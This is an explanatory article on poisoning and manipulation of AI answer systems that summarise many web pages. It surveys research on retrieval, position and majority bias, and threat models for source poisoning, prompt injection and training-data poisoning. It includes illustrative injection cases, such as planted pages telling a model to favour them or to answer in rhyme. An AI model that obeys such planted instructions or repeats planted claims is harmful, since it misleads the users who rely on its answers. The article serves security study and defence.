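# Poisoning and manipulation of AI answer systems that summarise several web sources

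## How does an AI answer system turn many web pages into one answer?

An AI answer system fetches web pages or other documents and writes one answer from them, usually with citations. Well-known examples include ChatGPT's web search, Perplexity and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's results pages. Such systems are now a common way to look things up. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), reported more than 1 billion monthly active users for AI Mode, the conversational form of Google Search. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* reports more than 1 billion weekly users for ChatGPT, although that count includes people who use it only for other tasks, such as getting help with an essay or code.

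An AI answer system is built around a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage with plausible words. On its own, the model can draw only on its training, which ended at some date. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gets around this limit by adding a search step. The search finds passages relevant to the question, the system places them in the model's input, and the model answers from them without being retrained.

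The writing half of this job is called multi-document summarisation (MDS), which means producing one summary from several documents on the same subject. Researchers worked on it long before anyone attached a language model to a search engine. An extractive summariser copies whole sentences from the documents, while an abstractive summariser composes new ones. AI answer systems mostly use the abstractive method, so a single sentence of an answer may combine claims from several pages without matching the wording of any of them.

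### From one question to several searches

An AI answer system may not search the web when someone asks an ordinary question, such as which home internet provider is best for working from home. According to Google's guide for developers, the model first assesses whether a search could improve the answer. Models differ in how often they then search. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, sent 380 requests to each of three models through their APIs, the interfaces that let other programs use a model. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini searched in 50% of cases, and Google's gemini-3.5-flash returned search data in 88%. Perplexity's Sonar, which has no option to skip the search, searched every time. When gpt-5.4-mini did not search, it still wrote a substantial answer, and no recent change to a web page could have affected it.

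If the system searches, it rarely uses the question as typed. Google's *AI features and your website* describes a "query fan-out", in which the system runs several related searches to produce one answer. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) put 651 questions about US home internet to small models behind ChatGPT and Gemini, repeated this 13 times, and recorded the searches the models generated. The ChatGPT model split each question into about four keyword searches and kept only 43% of the user's words. It added the current year to 23% of its searches and a brand the user had not mentioned to 28%. The question about working from home might become one search on reliability ratings, another on upload speeds, and a third that names a particular provider. Gemini's searches stayed closer to the original wording.

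The rewriting also starts afresh each time. When Chen and Koudas ran the same question twice on one day, ChatGPT's two sets of searches had only 2.7% of their members in common, and the two sets of cited pages 15%. Two people who ask the same thing may therefore get answers from largely different sources. (These measurements come from small models reached through an API, and the consumer apps may behave somewhat differently.)

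Each search returns a list of results. In Amazon's version, each result consists of a title, a web address and a short extract called a snippet, according to AWS's *Web Search*. If the first results do not answer the question, the model can reword its search and try again before writing an answer.

### Choosing passages and cutting them to fit

The results now have to compete for space in the model's input. Companies do not publish the details of this stage, but researchers have built open versions of it. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SAGEO Arena*, assembled one over a collection of 171,003 web documents, and wrote the whole process as a single expression:

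$$A_q = G(q, F(q, R_k(q, D)))$$

For a question *q* and a collection of documents *D*, the retriever *R* returns the *k* best candidates. The reranker *F* reorders them, and the generator *G*, a language model, writes the answer *A* from the top of the list. A page that the retriever misses therefore cannot reach the generator, however persuasive its text is.

Kim and colleagues' retriever does not treat a page as one block. It splits the body into passages and attaches to each passage the page's title, description, headings and structured data. It then ranks each of these elements separately by the words it shares with the question, and adds up the ranks:

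$$\text{score}(q,p) = \sum_{u} \frac{1}{\kappa + \text{rank}(q,u)}$$

Here *u* runs over the passage *p* and the elements attached to it, and κ is a constant that reduces the advantage of ranking first. A passage that does fairly well on every element can outrank one that comes first on its title alone. The reranker, a second model, is slower and more thorough. It processes the question and one passage together and scores how well they match.

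Commercial rankings seem to depend on more than how closely a page matches the search. In Chen and Koudas's data, a page's place in ChatGPT's own list correlated weakly with its closeness in meaning to the searches (0.20) and even more weakly with shared words (0.08). Most of the ordering must come from signals that outsiders cannot observe.

Systems differ in how much of each page they give the model. Some pass on only the search snippet, about 25 words. Others open the page. OpenAI's *Web search*, for example, lists separate actions for searching, opening a page and finding text within it. A sentence that someone adds to a page may fill half a snippet, but in a discussion thread of 19,000 characters, a 100-character sentence is only about half a percent of the text. However, the search engine chooses the snippet, so the added sentence may not appear in it.

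A system that opens full pages may not pass all of their text to the model. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, planted unguessable codes in test pages and asked the search tools of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to report them. OpenAI's tool downloaded Markdown, XML, CSV and Word files and then rejected them. None of the three returned text that a page displays only by running JavaScript, and xAI's tool stopped after the first half megabyte. The tools also kept copies of pages, so after the researchers changed a page, answers could repeat the old version for about half an hour with OpenAI and for a day or more with the other two. A person who opens a cited link may therefore see different text from what the model used.

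The system then cuts down the text it has collected. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) describes how three open-source systems do this. STORM joins the text of all its pages and keeps the first 4,000 words. Co-STORM does much the same with a limit of 1,000 words for each turn of a simulated conversation, and may bring back leftover text in later turns. Both can drop a sentence because it comes late in the text. OmniThink divides pages into pieces of about 1,000 characters and, for each section of its report, keeps the three pieces closest in meaning to that section, so a sentence can drop out because it strays from the topic.

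### Quick lookups and deep research

STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink are deep-research agents, AI systems that run many searches for one question and write a long cited report. Given the home internet question, a single-search tool would search once and answer in a paragraph or two, while a deep-research agent would split the question into parts (speed, price, outages, contracts), search for each, and use the results to frame further searches. STORM, for instance, researches a topic from three perspectives over three rounds of questions, arranges the material into an outline and writes the report from that. The agent stores its interim findings, so a claim it picks up early can influence later searches as well as the final text.

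Research agents differ from ordinary search tools by repeatedly searching and taking notes, though the boundary has blurred as ordinary tools have begun to run several searches too. The number of sources is a poor guide to which kind of system is in use. Across 176 questions, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov counted about 28 distinct pages per question for STORM, 12 or 13 for Co-STORM and 6 for OmniThink. The small ChatGPT model in Chen and Koudas's replay, doing ordinary search, consulted 26. Among commercial agents, Gemini Deep Research cited about 29 sources per report on the same questions as STORM, and OpenAI Deep Research cited about four.

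### Retrieved, cited, used

Once the model has the passages, it writes the answer, and the system attaches links to parts of the text. The order of the passages can affect which sources the model cites. Chen and Koudas showed models the same eight sources in different orders, and the ChatGPT model cited a given source in 60% of answers when that source came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini's model cited it about equally often in every position.

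Retrieving a page, citing it and using it in the answer are separate events, so the links are not a reliable record of where the answer came from. Most retrieved pages go uncited. The ChatGPT model cited about 3 of the 26 pages it consulted, and all 22,315 cited addresses were among the pages its searches had returned. It cited 44% of the pages listed first, against 3.5% of those listed eleventh to twentieth. OpenAI's tool lets developers request a full list of the addresses consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations that the user sees.

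A page can also be cited but contribute almost nothing to the answer, for example when a link sits beside a general remark while the figures come from elsewhere. A long list of citations is therefore weak evidence that each source mattered. Zhang, He and Yao (2026) tried to measure each page's contribution in *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*. They gave each cited page a score between 0 and 1, based on how often and how early the answer refers to it, how many paragraphs it appears in, and how much wording the two texts share. ChatGPT cited 6.9 pages per prompt with an average score of 0.27. Perplexity cited 16.4 with an average of 0.06, and Google's figures were close to Perplexity's. Some of that gap probably arises because sixteen pages cannot each appear in most of an answer's paragraphs. The score is also only an indirect measure of influence, because two pages that make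 the same point in similar words will both resemble the answer, whichever one the model used.

It is hardest to establish from outside that a system used a page when it did not cite that page. Chen and Koudas found that in 46% of cases where ChatGPT named a brand the question had not mentioned, no cited page named that brand. They attribute this largely to the model's memory, and their data support this. Among brands with equal support from cited pages, the odds of a mention were 5.8 times higher for those the model already recommended without searching. But some of the names may have come from the twenty-odd pages that ChatGPT consulted and did not cite, and a reader cannot tell which from the finished answer. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,481 medical questions that produced a Google AI Overview. Of those overviews, 327 cited no sources, and the rest cited 8.5 on average.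 Citations were less likely when the question was longer, more complex or riskier.

Citation counts can therefore mislead researchers studying manipulation, because they leave out altered pages that shaped an answer but weren't linked in it, and include linked pages that had little effect.

### What changes for the user

A conventional search engine returns a ranked list of links, and the user decides which to open and which to believe. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI answer system filters and merges sources before the user sees any of them. Someone scanning links about internet providers would notice that one is a company's sales page and another a complaint on a forum, but the written answer puts both into the same even prose. Users can check the linked sources, but few do. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites a study in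 which Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary in 1% of visits to pages that showed a summary.

A careful user might not find the same sources through an ordinary search. *User First Intelligence* also cites an audit of 55,393 queries, in which nearly 30% of the domains that Google's AI Overviews drew on were missing from the first page of ordinary results for the same query. The gap is wider for individual pages. Chen and Koudas found that 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 results for the same searches, though about half came from websites that did appear there. A high ranking in ordinary search therefore doesn't guarantee that a page will reach the model, which may still receive pages that few people would find by hand.

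Many of these sources are user-generated content (UGC), which means pages that ordinary users can add text to, such as Reddit threads and wikis. Citations tend to cluster on a few sites, and Reddit received 13% of Gemini's citations in the home internet data. A 25-word snippet leaves out most of the context that a person reading a full thread could see, such as who is speaking, how others replied and whether people are joking.

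Companies that want to appear in AI answers use generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means writing and placing web content so that AI answer systems retrieve, cite or repeat it. GEO is the successor to search engine optimisation (SEO), which aims for a high place in a list of links, and much of it is ordinary marketing. Early research on GEO mostly gave the model a fixed set of pages and tested which wording got the most attention. Kim and colleagues ran the full process and found that rewriting only the body of a page brought small gains at the writing stage but made the page harder to retrieve, so some rewritten pages dropped out of the results. A planted false claim also has to get through the search and the cutting before the model can repeat it.

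## Why is multi-document summarisation used as a model of AI search?

A planted page that survives the search and the cutting still has to compete with the other pages when the model writes its answer. Researchers can study that last step without building a search engine by giving a model several documents on one subject, asking for a summary, then changing one of the documents and asking again. Thota and Nilizadeh (2024) argued for using multi-document summarisation (MDS) as a model of AI search in *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions*. AI systems typically answer a question by summarising several sources, so in their view MDS "better simulates the information-gathering process" of such systems. MDS also lets researchers study a more practical attacker, because far more people could alter a few of the documents a system reads about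 a subject than could rewrite all of them.

Their example concerns fact-checking services, some of which use summarisation to process and present the claims they have checked. An attacker plants a fabricated story in several foreign news outlets, worded so that the service's summariser leaves it out. Nobody debunks the story, and it keeps spreading. The attacker needs no access to the model or its training data. In their experiments, small changes to the opening of the first document often removed its sentences from the summary. Someone attacking an AI answer system will more often want to insert a claim than to keep one out, but both attacks require a few altered documents to change a text that draws on many.

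### Where the comparison holds

Multi-document summarisation and AI search both blend their sources into one text. In *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025) explain that a misleading website occupies only one entry in a ranked list of search results and leaves the others unchanged, but can influence the whole text of a summary. They imagine someone asking what to do in Paris today. Three sources report a severe weather alert, while two promote a new outdoor amusement park and contain instructions telling the model to favour them. A summariser might recommend the park despite the weather alert.

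Multi-document summarisation and AI search also both leave out most of what they read. In *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights*, Huang, Laban and colleagues (2023) measured this for summarisation using DiverseSumm, a collection of 245 news stories with ten articles on each. For every story, they gathered questions that different articles answered differently and counted how many of those answers a summary included. GPT-4's summaries were faithful to the articles (human judges accepted 96% of their sentences) but covered only about 37% of the answers. GPT-4 could take in only five sentences from each article, but this was probably not the main reason for the low coverage, because a version of GPT-3.5 that read the articles in full covered 36%. The summaries were more likely to include an answer if many articles gave it. A claim that appears on only one altered page out of ten is therefore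 less likely to be included than one that appears on most of them.

The sources may also contradict each other. A summariser can report the disagreement, choose a side, or write something vague enough to fit both, and an AI answer system has the same options.

### Where it breaks down

An MDS experiment starts from a fixed set of documents, so it tests only the generator *G* in Kim and colleagues' formula for the full search process, not the retriever *R* or the reranker *F*. It often leaves out the question *q* as well. It therefore cannot detect a problem they found, which is that some rewritten pages dropped out of the search results.

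Results from multi-document summarisation are best treated as evidence about uptake, meaning whether the attacker's claim appears in the answer once the altered text has reached the model. They don't measure exposure, meaning whether the text reaches the model at all, so they make attacks look easier than they are.

In other ways MDS may understate the danger. The experimenter decides the document order, whereas a search system orders pages by rank, so an attacker who can raise a page's rank may also get it placed first. MDS also has no user question to answer. A general summary of ten pages about an internet provider might ignore a single remark about its data cap, but if a user asks about the cap and only one page mentions it, the answer will probably rest on that page alone.

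The test collections can also differ from web search. Multi-News, one of the two collections that Thota and Nilizadeh used, has fewer than three articles per subject on average, so one altered article makes up more than a third of the sources. An AI answer system might read 20 or more sources.

### Synthesis as a weighted average

What should a summary do when its sources disagree? DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, gave a formal answer. Suppose each of *n* sources expresses some quantity, such as how much a critic liked a film, and call its value in source *j* $z_j$. The summary expresses a value too, and that value should match an aggregate of the sources:

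$$z = G(z_1,\dots,z_n)$$

For the subjects they studied, they took *G* to be a weighted mean. With weights that add up to 1, this is

$$z = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j z_j, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j = 1.$$

If ten pages all call an internet provider reliable and each is scored +1, their mean score is 1. An attacker then edits one page to call the provider unreliable, which changes its score to −1. If each page has a weight of 0.1, the mean falls to 0.8, and a good summary would still be strongly positive. But if the edited page has a weight of 0.4, the mean falls to 0.2, and the summary should be lukewarm.

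Flipping a source from +1 to −1 lowers the mean by twice its weight. If all ten pages start positive and have equal weights, the attacker has to flip six to make the mean negative. If one page has a weight of 0.4 and the other nine share the rest equally, flipping that page and any two others is enough. The attacker needs fewer flips if some pages are already negative. With six positive and four negative pages of equal weight, the mean is 0.2, and flipping one positive page brings it to zero.

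A summariser can reasonably give sources unequal weight. Medical reviewers give more weight to trials that measure an effect more precisely, and a summariser should give more weight to a regulator's speed measurements than to an anonymous comment. The danger is that some of the weight may come from things an attacker can control, such as a page's place in the list.

A weighted mean suits opinions and measured effects better than plain facts. If nine pages give a monthly price of $50 and one gives $30, an equally weighted mean is $48, which is not the right answer. The formula also does not account for prompt injection (text in a source that gives the model instructions). If the model follows an instruction in one source to ignore the others, that source has changed their weights as well as its own.

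### Film reviews and medical trials

DeYoung and colleagues then tested how closely real summarisers follow the formula. One of their collections came from Rotten Tomatoes, a website whose staff condense critics' reviews of each film into a short consensus. The collection covers 9,095 films and about 244,000 reviews. A typical film has 27 reviews of about 31 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), which is roughly what a model would get from a search tool that returned two dozen snippets. The target value was the Tomatometer, the share of a film's reviews that are positive. To compare the summaries with this target, the researchers used a separate model that scored the sentiment of each one.

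The tests covered general summarisers of the time (Pegasus, Longformer, PRIMERA and several sizes of T5 and Flan-T5), four systems from research on summarising opinions (QT, PlanSum, AceSum and REFLECT), and GPT-4. The table shows how well the sentiment of the summaries tracked that of the reviews for some of these systems. An R² of 1 would mean that one predicts the other perfectly, and 0 that it doesn't help predict it.

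| Summariser | R² with all reviews | R² after deleting some reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.808 | 0.457 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.611 | 0.551 |
| PRIMERA | 0.608 | 0.572 |
| QT | 0.592 | 0.634 |
| AceSum | 0.158 | 0.177 |
| Human writers | 0.697 | not tested |

GPT-4 did better than the human writers, and every other system did worse. DeYoung and colleagues were not sure why GPT-4 scored so well, but suggested that length might explain it, since GPT-4 wrote about 133 tokens per film and the humans about 31. A longer text gives the sentiment model more to analyse.

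For the second column, the researchers took films with mixed reviews and deleted 10% of the positive ones, then 20%, and so on up to all of them. They did the same with the negative reviews. A perfect summariser would change its tone in step with the reviews. The models generally changed theirs too little, and only a large shift in the reviews moved the summary much. Their summaries also tended to be either clearly positive or clearly negative.

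GPT-4's score fell the furthest. The researchers could only guess why, but one suggestion was that models had memorised the original consensus texts during training. If so, GPT-4 could describe a film's reception accurately without relying much on the reviews in its input, so deleting some of them would make little difference to its output.

The order of the reviews should make no difference, and the researchers tested this by shuffling each film's reviews 100 times. For GPT-4, they used 100 inputs and shuffled each only ten times to save money. The sentiment of the summaries varied noticeably with the order. It varied less for GPT-4 than for most systems, and not at all for QT, which ignores order by design.

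The other collection contained about 2,600 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of clinical trials. A program called RobotReviewer judged from the text of each summary whether it reported a statistically significant effect of the treatment. GPT-4's summaries scored 0.628 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed effects and false ones, while the human-written summaries scored 0.577. In 139 reviews with conflicting evidence, the researchers removed trials so that the overall finding should reverse, and GPT-4's score fell to 0.511. Changing only the order of the trials made some summaries switch between reporting an effect and reporting none.

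The medical results deserve less confidence than the film results. RobotReviewer identified the true finding in 68.6% of the human-written summaries. About two-thirds of the reviews found no significant effect, so a program that always answered "no effect" would have scored about the same.

Summarisers' slow response to changes in the mix of sources is an obstacle for an attacker. Altering one review out of 27 may not visibly change the summary. But when the sources are evenly split and the summariser jumps between positive and negative, a few edits might be enough to switch the summary from one to the other. Sensitivity to order helps the attacker because a source's influence then depends partly on its position, so a page that should have a weight of 0.1 could end up with more.

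DeYoung and colleagues also tried a remedy in which they generated several summaries, estimated the right aggregate from the inputs, and kept the summary closest to that estimate. This raised PRIMERA's R² from 0.608 to 0.749 but barely changed GPT-4's. The method would not stop an attacker, because altering a source also alters the estimate.

### How newer models handle conflicting sources

The DeYoung and DiverseSumm results are dated. The most capable model in either study was a 2023 version of GPT-4, and researchers have since repeated parts of the work on later models. They have studied the effect of source order more than how little summaries change when sources are deleted. The order effect persists in some tasks and has nearly vanished in others.

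Google's AI Overviews motivated the experiment in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025). Ma collected 40 sets of three news articles about abortion (one supportive, one neutral and one opposed) and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to write a neutral overview of each set for each of the six possible article orders. The overviews were closer in meaning to whichever article came first. The effect was modest. Position accounted for roughly 4% to 7% of the variation in similarity, and measures of shared wording and factual consistency showed no significant difference.

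Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, came closer to measuring the weights in the formula. They gave seven models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sets of conflicting evidence to summarise. To calculate how much each piece of evidence contributed to a summary, they gave a separate model different combinations of the evidence and measured the probability it assigned to the summary's text. Earlier pieces contributed more to the summaries from all seven models.

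The imbalance was largest in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When the evidence described different people or things with the same name, the first piece accounted for 69% of the total contribution. These sets averaged about three pieces, so an equal share would have been roughly a third. On questions with several points of view, the first piece accounted for 35%, against an equal share of about 22%. A weight of 0.4 for one source is therefore plausible, at least for a small model with few sources.

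Larger models draw more evenly on the pieces they summarise. Yang and colleagues scored imbalance from 0 (all pieces contribute equally) to 100 (one piece contributes everything). On the task with several points of view, GPT-5 scored 29.8 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 36.9. The gap was wider on the task with shared names, where GPT-5 scored 26.1 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 41.5. These scores are estimates that agreed only moderately with human judgements of the same summaries, although two humans agreed with each other no better.

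Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, found that a document's position mattered much less. They gave models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer to a question, and varied that document's position. In English, GPT-5.2's accuracy differed by only 2.1 percentage points between the best and worst positions, and a very small model's by 6.8. They also concluded that position has almost no effect on models that reason at length before answering.

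The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Li and colleagues' models had to find the one relevant document among 20, and nothing in the other 19 competed with it. Yang and colleagues' models had to divide their attention between sources that were all relevant. When an attacker adds a false claim to web search results, the task is like Yang and colleagues' if honest pages also address the question, and closer to Li and colleagues' if none of them does.

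The number of pages supporting a view matters as well as their position. In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) describe a tendency of language models to smooth over disagreement and over-represent the majority view. They found that sufficiently large models could combine conflicting views well, but not consistently across model families. A bias towards the majority makes a single altered page less effective but helps an attacker who can plant enough pages to look like a majority.

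Models can also follow weak sources. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) gave 24 models the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews and asked 284 questions that the reviews had answered. The best model, DeepSeek V3, gave the reviewers' answer 62% of the time. It did so in 92% of cases when every study on its own supported that answer, and in 41% when none did. Part of that gap may come from the method, because the researchers used DeepSeek V3 itself to judge which answer each study supported. But the models also relied too heavily on poor-quality studies, even when told to consider the strength of the evidence.

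A model may not point out contradictions between its sources. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (Hossain and Karmaker, 2026) tested 14 open models on pairs of texts about the same event or topic, asking them to extract every point on which the two conflicted. The best, Gemma-4-31B, reached an F1 of 49%, compared with more than 75% for points that appeared in just one text. The models did much better when given a pair of sentences and asked whether the two conflicted, so the hard part was finding the matching sentences in two full texts. AI answer systems have to find them across many pages, usually without being asked to look for conflicts.

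## What can an attacker change, and what must the attacker know?

Whether an attacker can exploit these weaknesses depends on what they can alter. Security researchers state their assumptions about the attacker in a threat model, and these models differ mainly in the attacker's goal, access, knowledge and budget. One study may assume an attacker who can add documents to a private collection, while another assumes one who can only create an account on a public forum, so their success rates are not directly comparable.

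### What the attacker wants

Much of the research concerns an attacker who wants a system to give a particular wrong answer to a particular question. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system that names Tim Cook when asked who runs OpenAI. Such a question has one right answer, so it is easy to check whether the attack worked.

Commercial attackers more often want to insert something into the answer. In the study of deep-research agents by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker tries to get an invented business or product into a report without otherwise making the report worse. An attacker may also want to tilt an opinion, for instance by making an answer favour one side of a debate.

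An attacker may also want to suppress a claim, true or false. One way is to edit the document that contains it, as Thota and Nilizadeh's attacker does to hide a fabricated story from fact-checkers. Another is to flood the collection with irrelevant documents so that the search no longer returns the relevant ones. *RAGuard* (2026) describes this attack, but the defence it proposes does not address it, because a filter on retrieved text cannot bring back a document that the search missed. Readers are also less likely to notice an omission than a false statement, because an omission gives them no text to check.

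*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on RAG systems, also includes untargeted attacks, which make a system less reliable across many questions.

### Where the attacker can write

Anyone with an ordinary account can edit a wiki or comment on a forum, and anyone with a little money can run a website. Writing to a company's private document store usually requires an insider. To alter training data, an attacker must get material into the examples a developer uses to build a model.

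In *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, Mochizuki, Noguchi and colleagues (2026) call the difficulty of publishing on a site its content-injection barrier. The barrier is low for social platforms and self-owned sites, medium for news outlets and companies with editors, and high for universities and governments. In May 2026 they asked three models with web search about US and Japanese political parties. GPT-5 took at most 0.1% of its citations from low-barrier sites, while Gemini 2.5 Flash took 12.9% for US parties and 17.2% for Japanese ones.

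The share of citations that came from a party's own sites also depended on which party the question was about. Those sites supplied 86.8% of GPT-5's citations for US opposition parties but 10.3% for the ruling Republican Party. For Claude and Gemini, the Republican figure was 0.9%. People outside the party therefore wrote nearly all the evidence cited in answers about the Republicans, although most of it came from outlets with editors.

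*Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, put the low-barrier share at about 30%. The two studies used different questions and partly different models, so the drop may not be a trend. The earlier study also found that answers tended to reflect low-barrier sources less closely than other sources.

These categories probably make some sites look easier to use than they are. In 2025 Mochizuki and colleagues counted Reddit as low-barrier because posting there takes only registration. But when Liu and colleagues tried to post from new accounts on 22 platforms, Reddit was one of the harder ones, because it required a record of well-received posts and its communities strictly deleted unwelcome ones. Fifteen of the 22 platforms had low or medium barriers to both joining and posting. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how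 long a planted comment would survive moderation. Nobody will delete a page on a personal website, but the search may never return it.

### What the attacker knows and can spend

*Joint-GCG* (2025) assumes the most knowledge. Its attacker has full ("white-box") access to both the retriever and the model that writes the answer, and can calculate how each change to a planted text would affect them. Zou and colleagues also test an attacker with white-box access, but only to the retriever. They point out that some products, such as NVIDIA's ChatRTX, use a retriever that anyone can download, and that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. White-box access is unrealistic for a commercial search engine. An attacker could instead prepare the text on a public model and hope that it also works on the real one, which *Joint-GCG* treats as a weaker, "gray-box" attack.

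Papers use the term "black-box" access less consistently. In Tran and colleagues' survey, a black-box attacker can send queries to the retriever and see the results, whereas Zou and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot query it. Anyone can query a web search engine, so a real attacker would know more in this respect than the one Zou and colleagues assume.

In another respect, a real attacker would know less than Zou and colleagues' attacker, who knows the exact question in advance. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT ran almost entirely different searches when asked the same question twice, so knowing the question would help an attacker less on the web than in a fixed collection. Zhang and colleagues' attacker knows only the topic and looks for pages that repeatedly appear in searches about it. In their experiments, however, Zhang and colleagues picked the target pages from logs of the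 agents' own searches. An attacker could produce such logs by running an open-source agent, but commercial agents show outsiders only the pages they cite.

Studies differ even more in how much text they assume an attacker can plant. *ToxicRAG* (2026) allows one planted document per question. Zou and colleagues planted five per question in a collection of 2.7 million texts, or about 0.0002% of it. *RAGuard* tests collections in which 5% to 30% of the material is false. The attacker's share of the collection matters less than their share of the passages given to the model. If a system passes on only five passages, five planted texts could fill the model's whole input.

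Outside the laboratory, manipulation can involve very large numbers of articles. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced a Chinese network that publishes articles for paying clients. They analysed 1,985 of its accounts and classed 466,357 of the articles as paid promotion. A client of such a network needs money but no accounts or technical skill.

### Which assumptions fit the open web?

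The table compares what the main studies assume. The last row describes a real operation, so its entries are observations.

| Study | Goal | Access | Knowledge | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Chosen wrong answer | Add texts to a collection | Exact question; in one version, the retriever's internals | Five texts per question in the main tests |
| *ToxicRAG* | Chosen wrong answer | Add texts to a collection | Exact question | One document per question |
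| *RAGuard* | Change answers with false facts | Add passages to a collection | No access to the model, the questions or the prompt | 5% to 30% of the collection |
| Thota and Nilizadeh, edited documents | Make an opening sentence disappear | Edit the first document | Which document comes first; for some edits, the original summary | Small edits to one document |
| Thota and Nilizadeh, training data | Change how the model summarises | Alter training examples | The model's internals | Some of the training examples and a few powerful processors |
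| Zhang and colleagues | Insert an invented business or product | Add text to public pages | Topic and search results | One page, three pages or a whole forum |
| Liu and colleagues | Get planted articles cited and repeated | Post from ordinary accounts | Which sites each system tends to cite | Nine articles per topic in the first test |
| Tang and colleagues | Promote paying clients | Publish through a network of accounts | Unknown | Hundreds of thousands of articles |

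Zhang and colleagues object that attacks on RAG systems generally assume the attacker can write to the collection, which is often unrealistic when a company owns or curates it. *ToxicRAG* explicitly leaves out of scope whether a real deployment would grant such access. Studies of GEO avoid this problem, since anyone can publish a web page, but many of them assume that the system will retrieve the page. Zhang and colleagues note that getting pages into ordinary search results is hard enough to support an industry worth more than $80 billion a year.

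The objection is right about access but only partly right about retrieval. Zou and colleagues' texts do have to rank among the top results, and part of each text is designed to get it there. However, their retriever ranks texts only by similarity to the question. In Chen and Koudas's data, similarity was only weakly related to the order of ChatGPT's results, so a text that closely matches the question would have less of an advantage in ChatGPT.

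A realistic attacker on the open web can post on some public sites, try out searches and guess what people will ask about, but cannot see inside the retriever, delete honest pages at will or decide which page the model reads first. Zhang, Liu and their colleagues assume an attacker closest to this one. The studies in which the attacker has write access to a collection fit a company chatbot that answers from internal files. Few people can add to those files, but someone who can may face a simpler retriever and fewer competing documents.

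### False claims, instructions and altered training data

People use "poisoning" for several different attacks. Suppose a town library closes at six, and people ask an AI answer system about its hours.

In source poisoning, an attacker puts false information in a source that the system uses. For example, someone might edit a town's wiki page to give the wrong closing time for the library. The system then repeats the wrong time, even though the model is working as its developers intended.

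In prompt injection, someone adds a line to the page asking any AI that reads it to answer in rhyme. The line makes no claim about the library, and it works only if the model follows it as an instruction instead of treating it as part of the page.

In training-data poisoning, an attacker adds misleading examples to the data a summariser learns from, such as many library summaries that leave out opening hours. The trained model then tends to leave out opening hours for every library, including those whose web pages nobody has altered.

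Correcting the wiki page removes the false closing time once any stored copies expire, but it would not fix a model that has learned to omit opening hours. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) considers training-data poisoning difficult because the attacker needs control over the training process. The real cases it describes, including Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016, involved systems that kept learning from new material after release.

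Zou and colleagues argue that injected instructions are easier to detect than false claims, and cite earlier work that detected such instructions with few errors. A false closing time, for example, looks just like a true one. But false claims and instructions are not always separate. One page can contain both, and a sentence such as "every other guide is out of date" is a claim that also pushes the model to ignore its other sources.

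Official terms do not follow these distinctions closely. According to Tang and colleagues, China's internet regulator has described malicious GEO marketing as a form of AI data poisoning, although the articles involved are an example of source poisoning. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the 2026 list from OWASP, a software security organisation. Prompt injection comes first, and data and model poisoning is a separate entry. None of the ten headings is specifically about false claims in retrieved pages, though "misinformation" may cover some of them.

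### Exposure and uptake

To insert a claim, the attacker needs the altered text to reach the model (exposure, *E*) and the model to repeat the claim in its answer (a mention, *M*). Some answers might contain the claim even without exposure, so the full probability of a mention is

$$\Pr(M) = \Pr(E)\Pr(M \mid E) + \Pr(\text{not } E)\Pr(M \mid \text{not } E).$$

If the claim never appears without exposure, the last term is zero, which leaves

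$$\Pr(M) = \Pr(E) \times \Pr(M \mid E).$$

The second factor is the rate of uptake. Researchers can usually make the last term zero by planting an invented item that the model cannot know from its training or find on other pages. Zhang and colleagues did this and saw no mentions without exposure. When they altered one page for the agent Co-STORM, exposure was 60.6% and uptake was 50.6%. Multiplying these gives the 30.7% of reports that mentioned the planted name.

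Suppose someone adds an invented internet provider to a forum thread, and 1,000 people then ask an answer system which provider to choose. The altered text reaches the model for 600 of those questions, and half of the 600 answers name the invented provider. It therefore appears in 300 of the 1,000 answers, an overall rate of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

A researcher who pastes the altered thread into the model's input sets exposure to 1, so the experiment's rate of 0.5 is the uptake alone. If the search returned the thread for only 20 of the 1,000 people, about 10 would see the invented provider, but the experiment would still give 0.5.

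*SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (2026), a study of attacks on AI recommendations, includes tests of this kind, which replay a fixed set of pages to a model, but cautions that such a replay does not behave like live search. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) covers the other factor by measuring whether planted documents get into the retrieved set and how much honest evidence remains. It does not measure whether a model then follows the planted documents.

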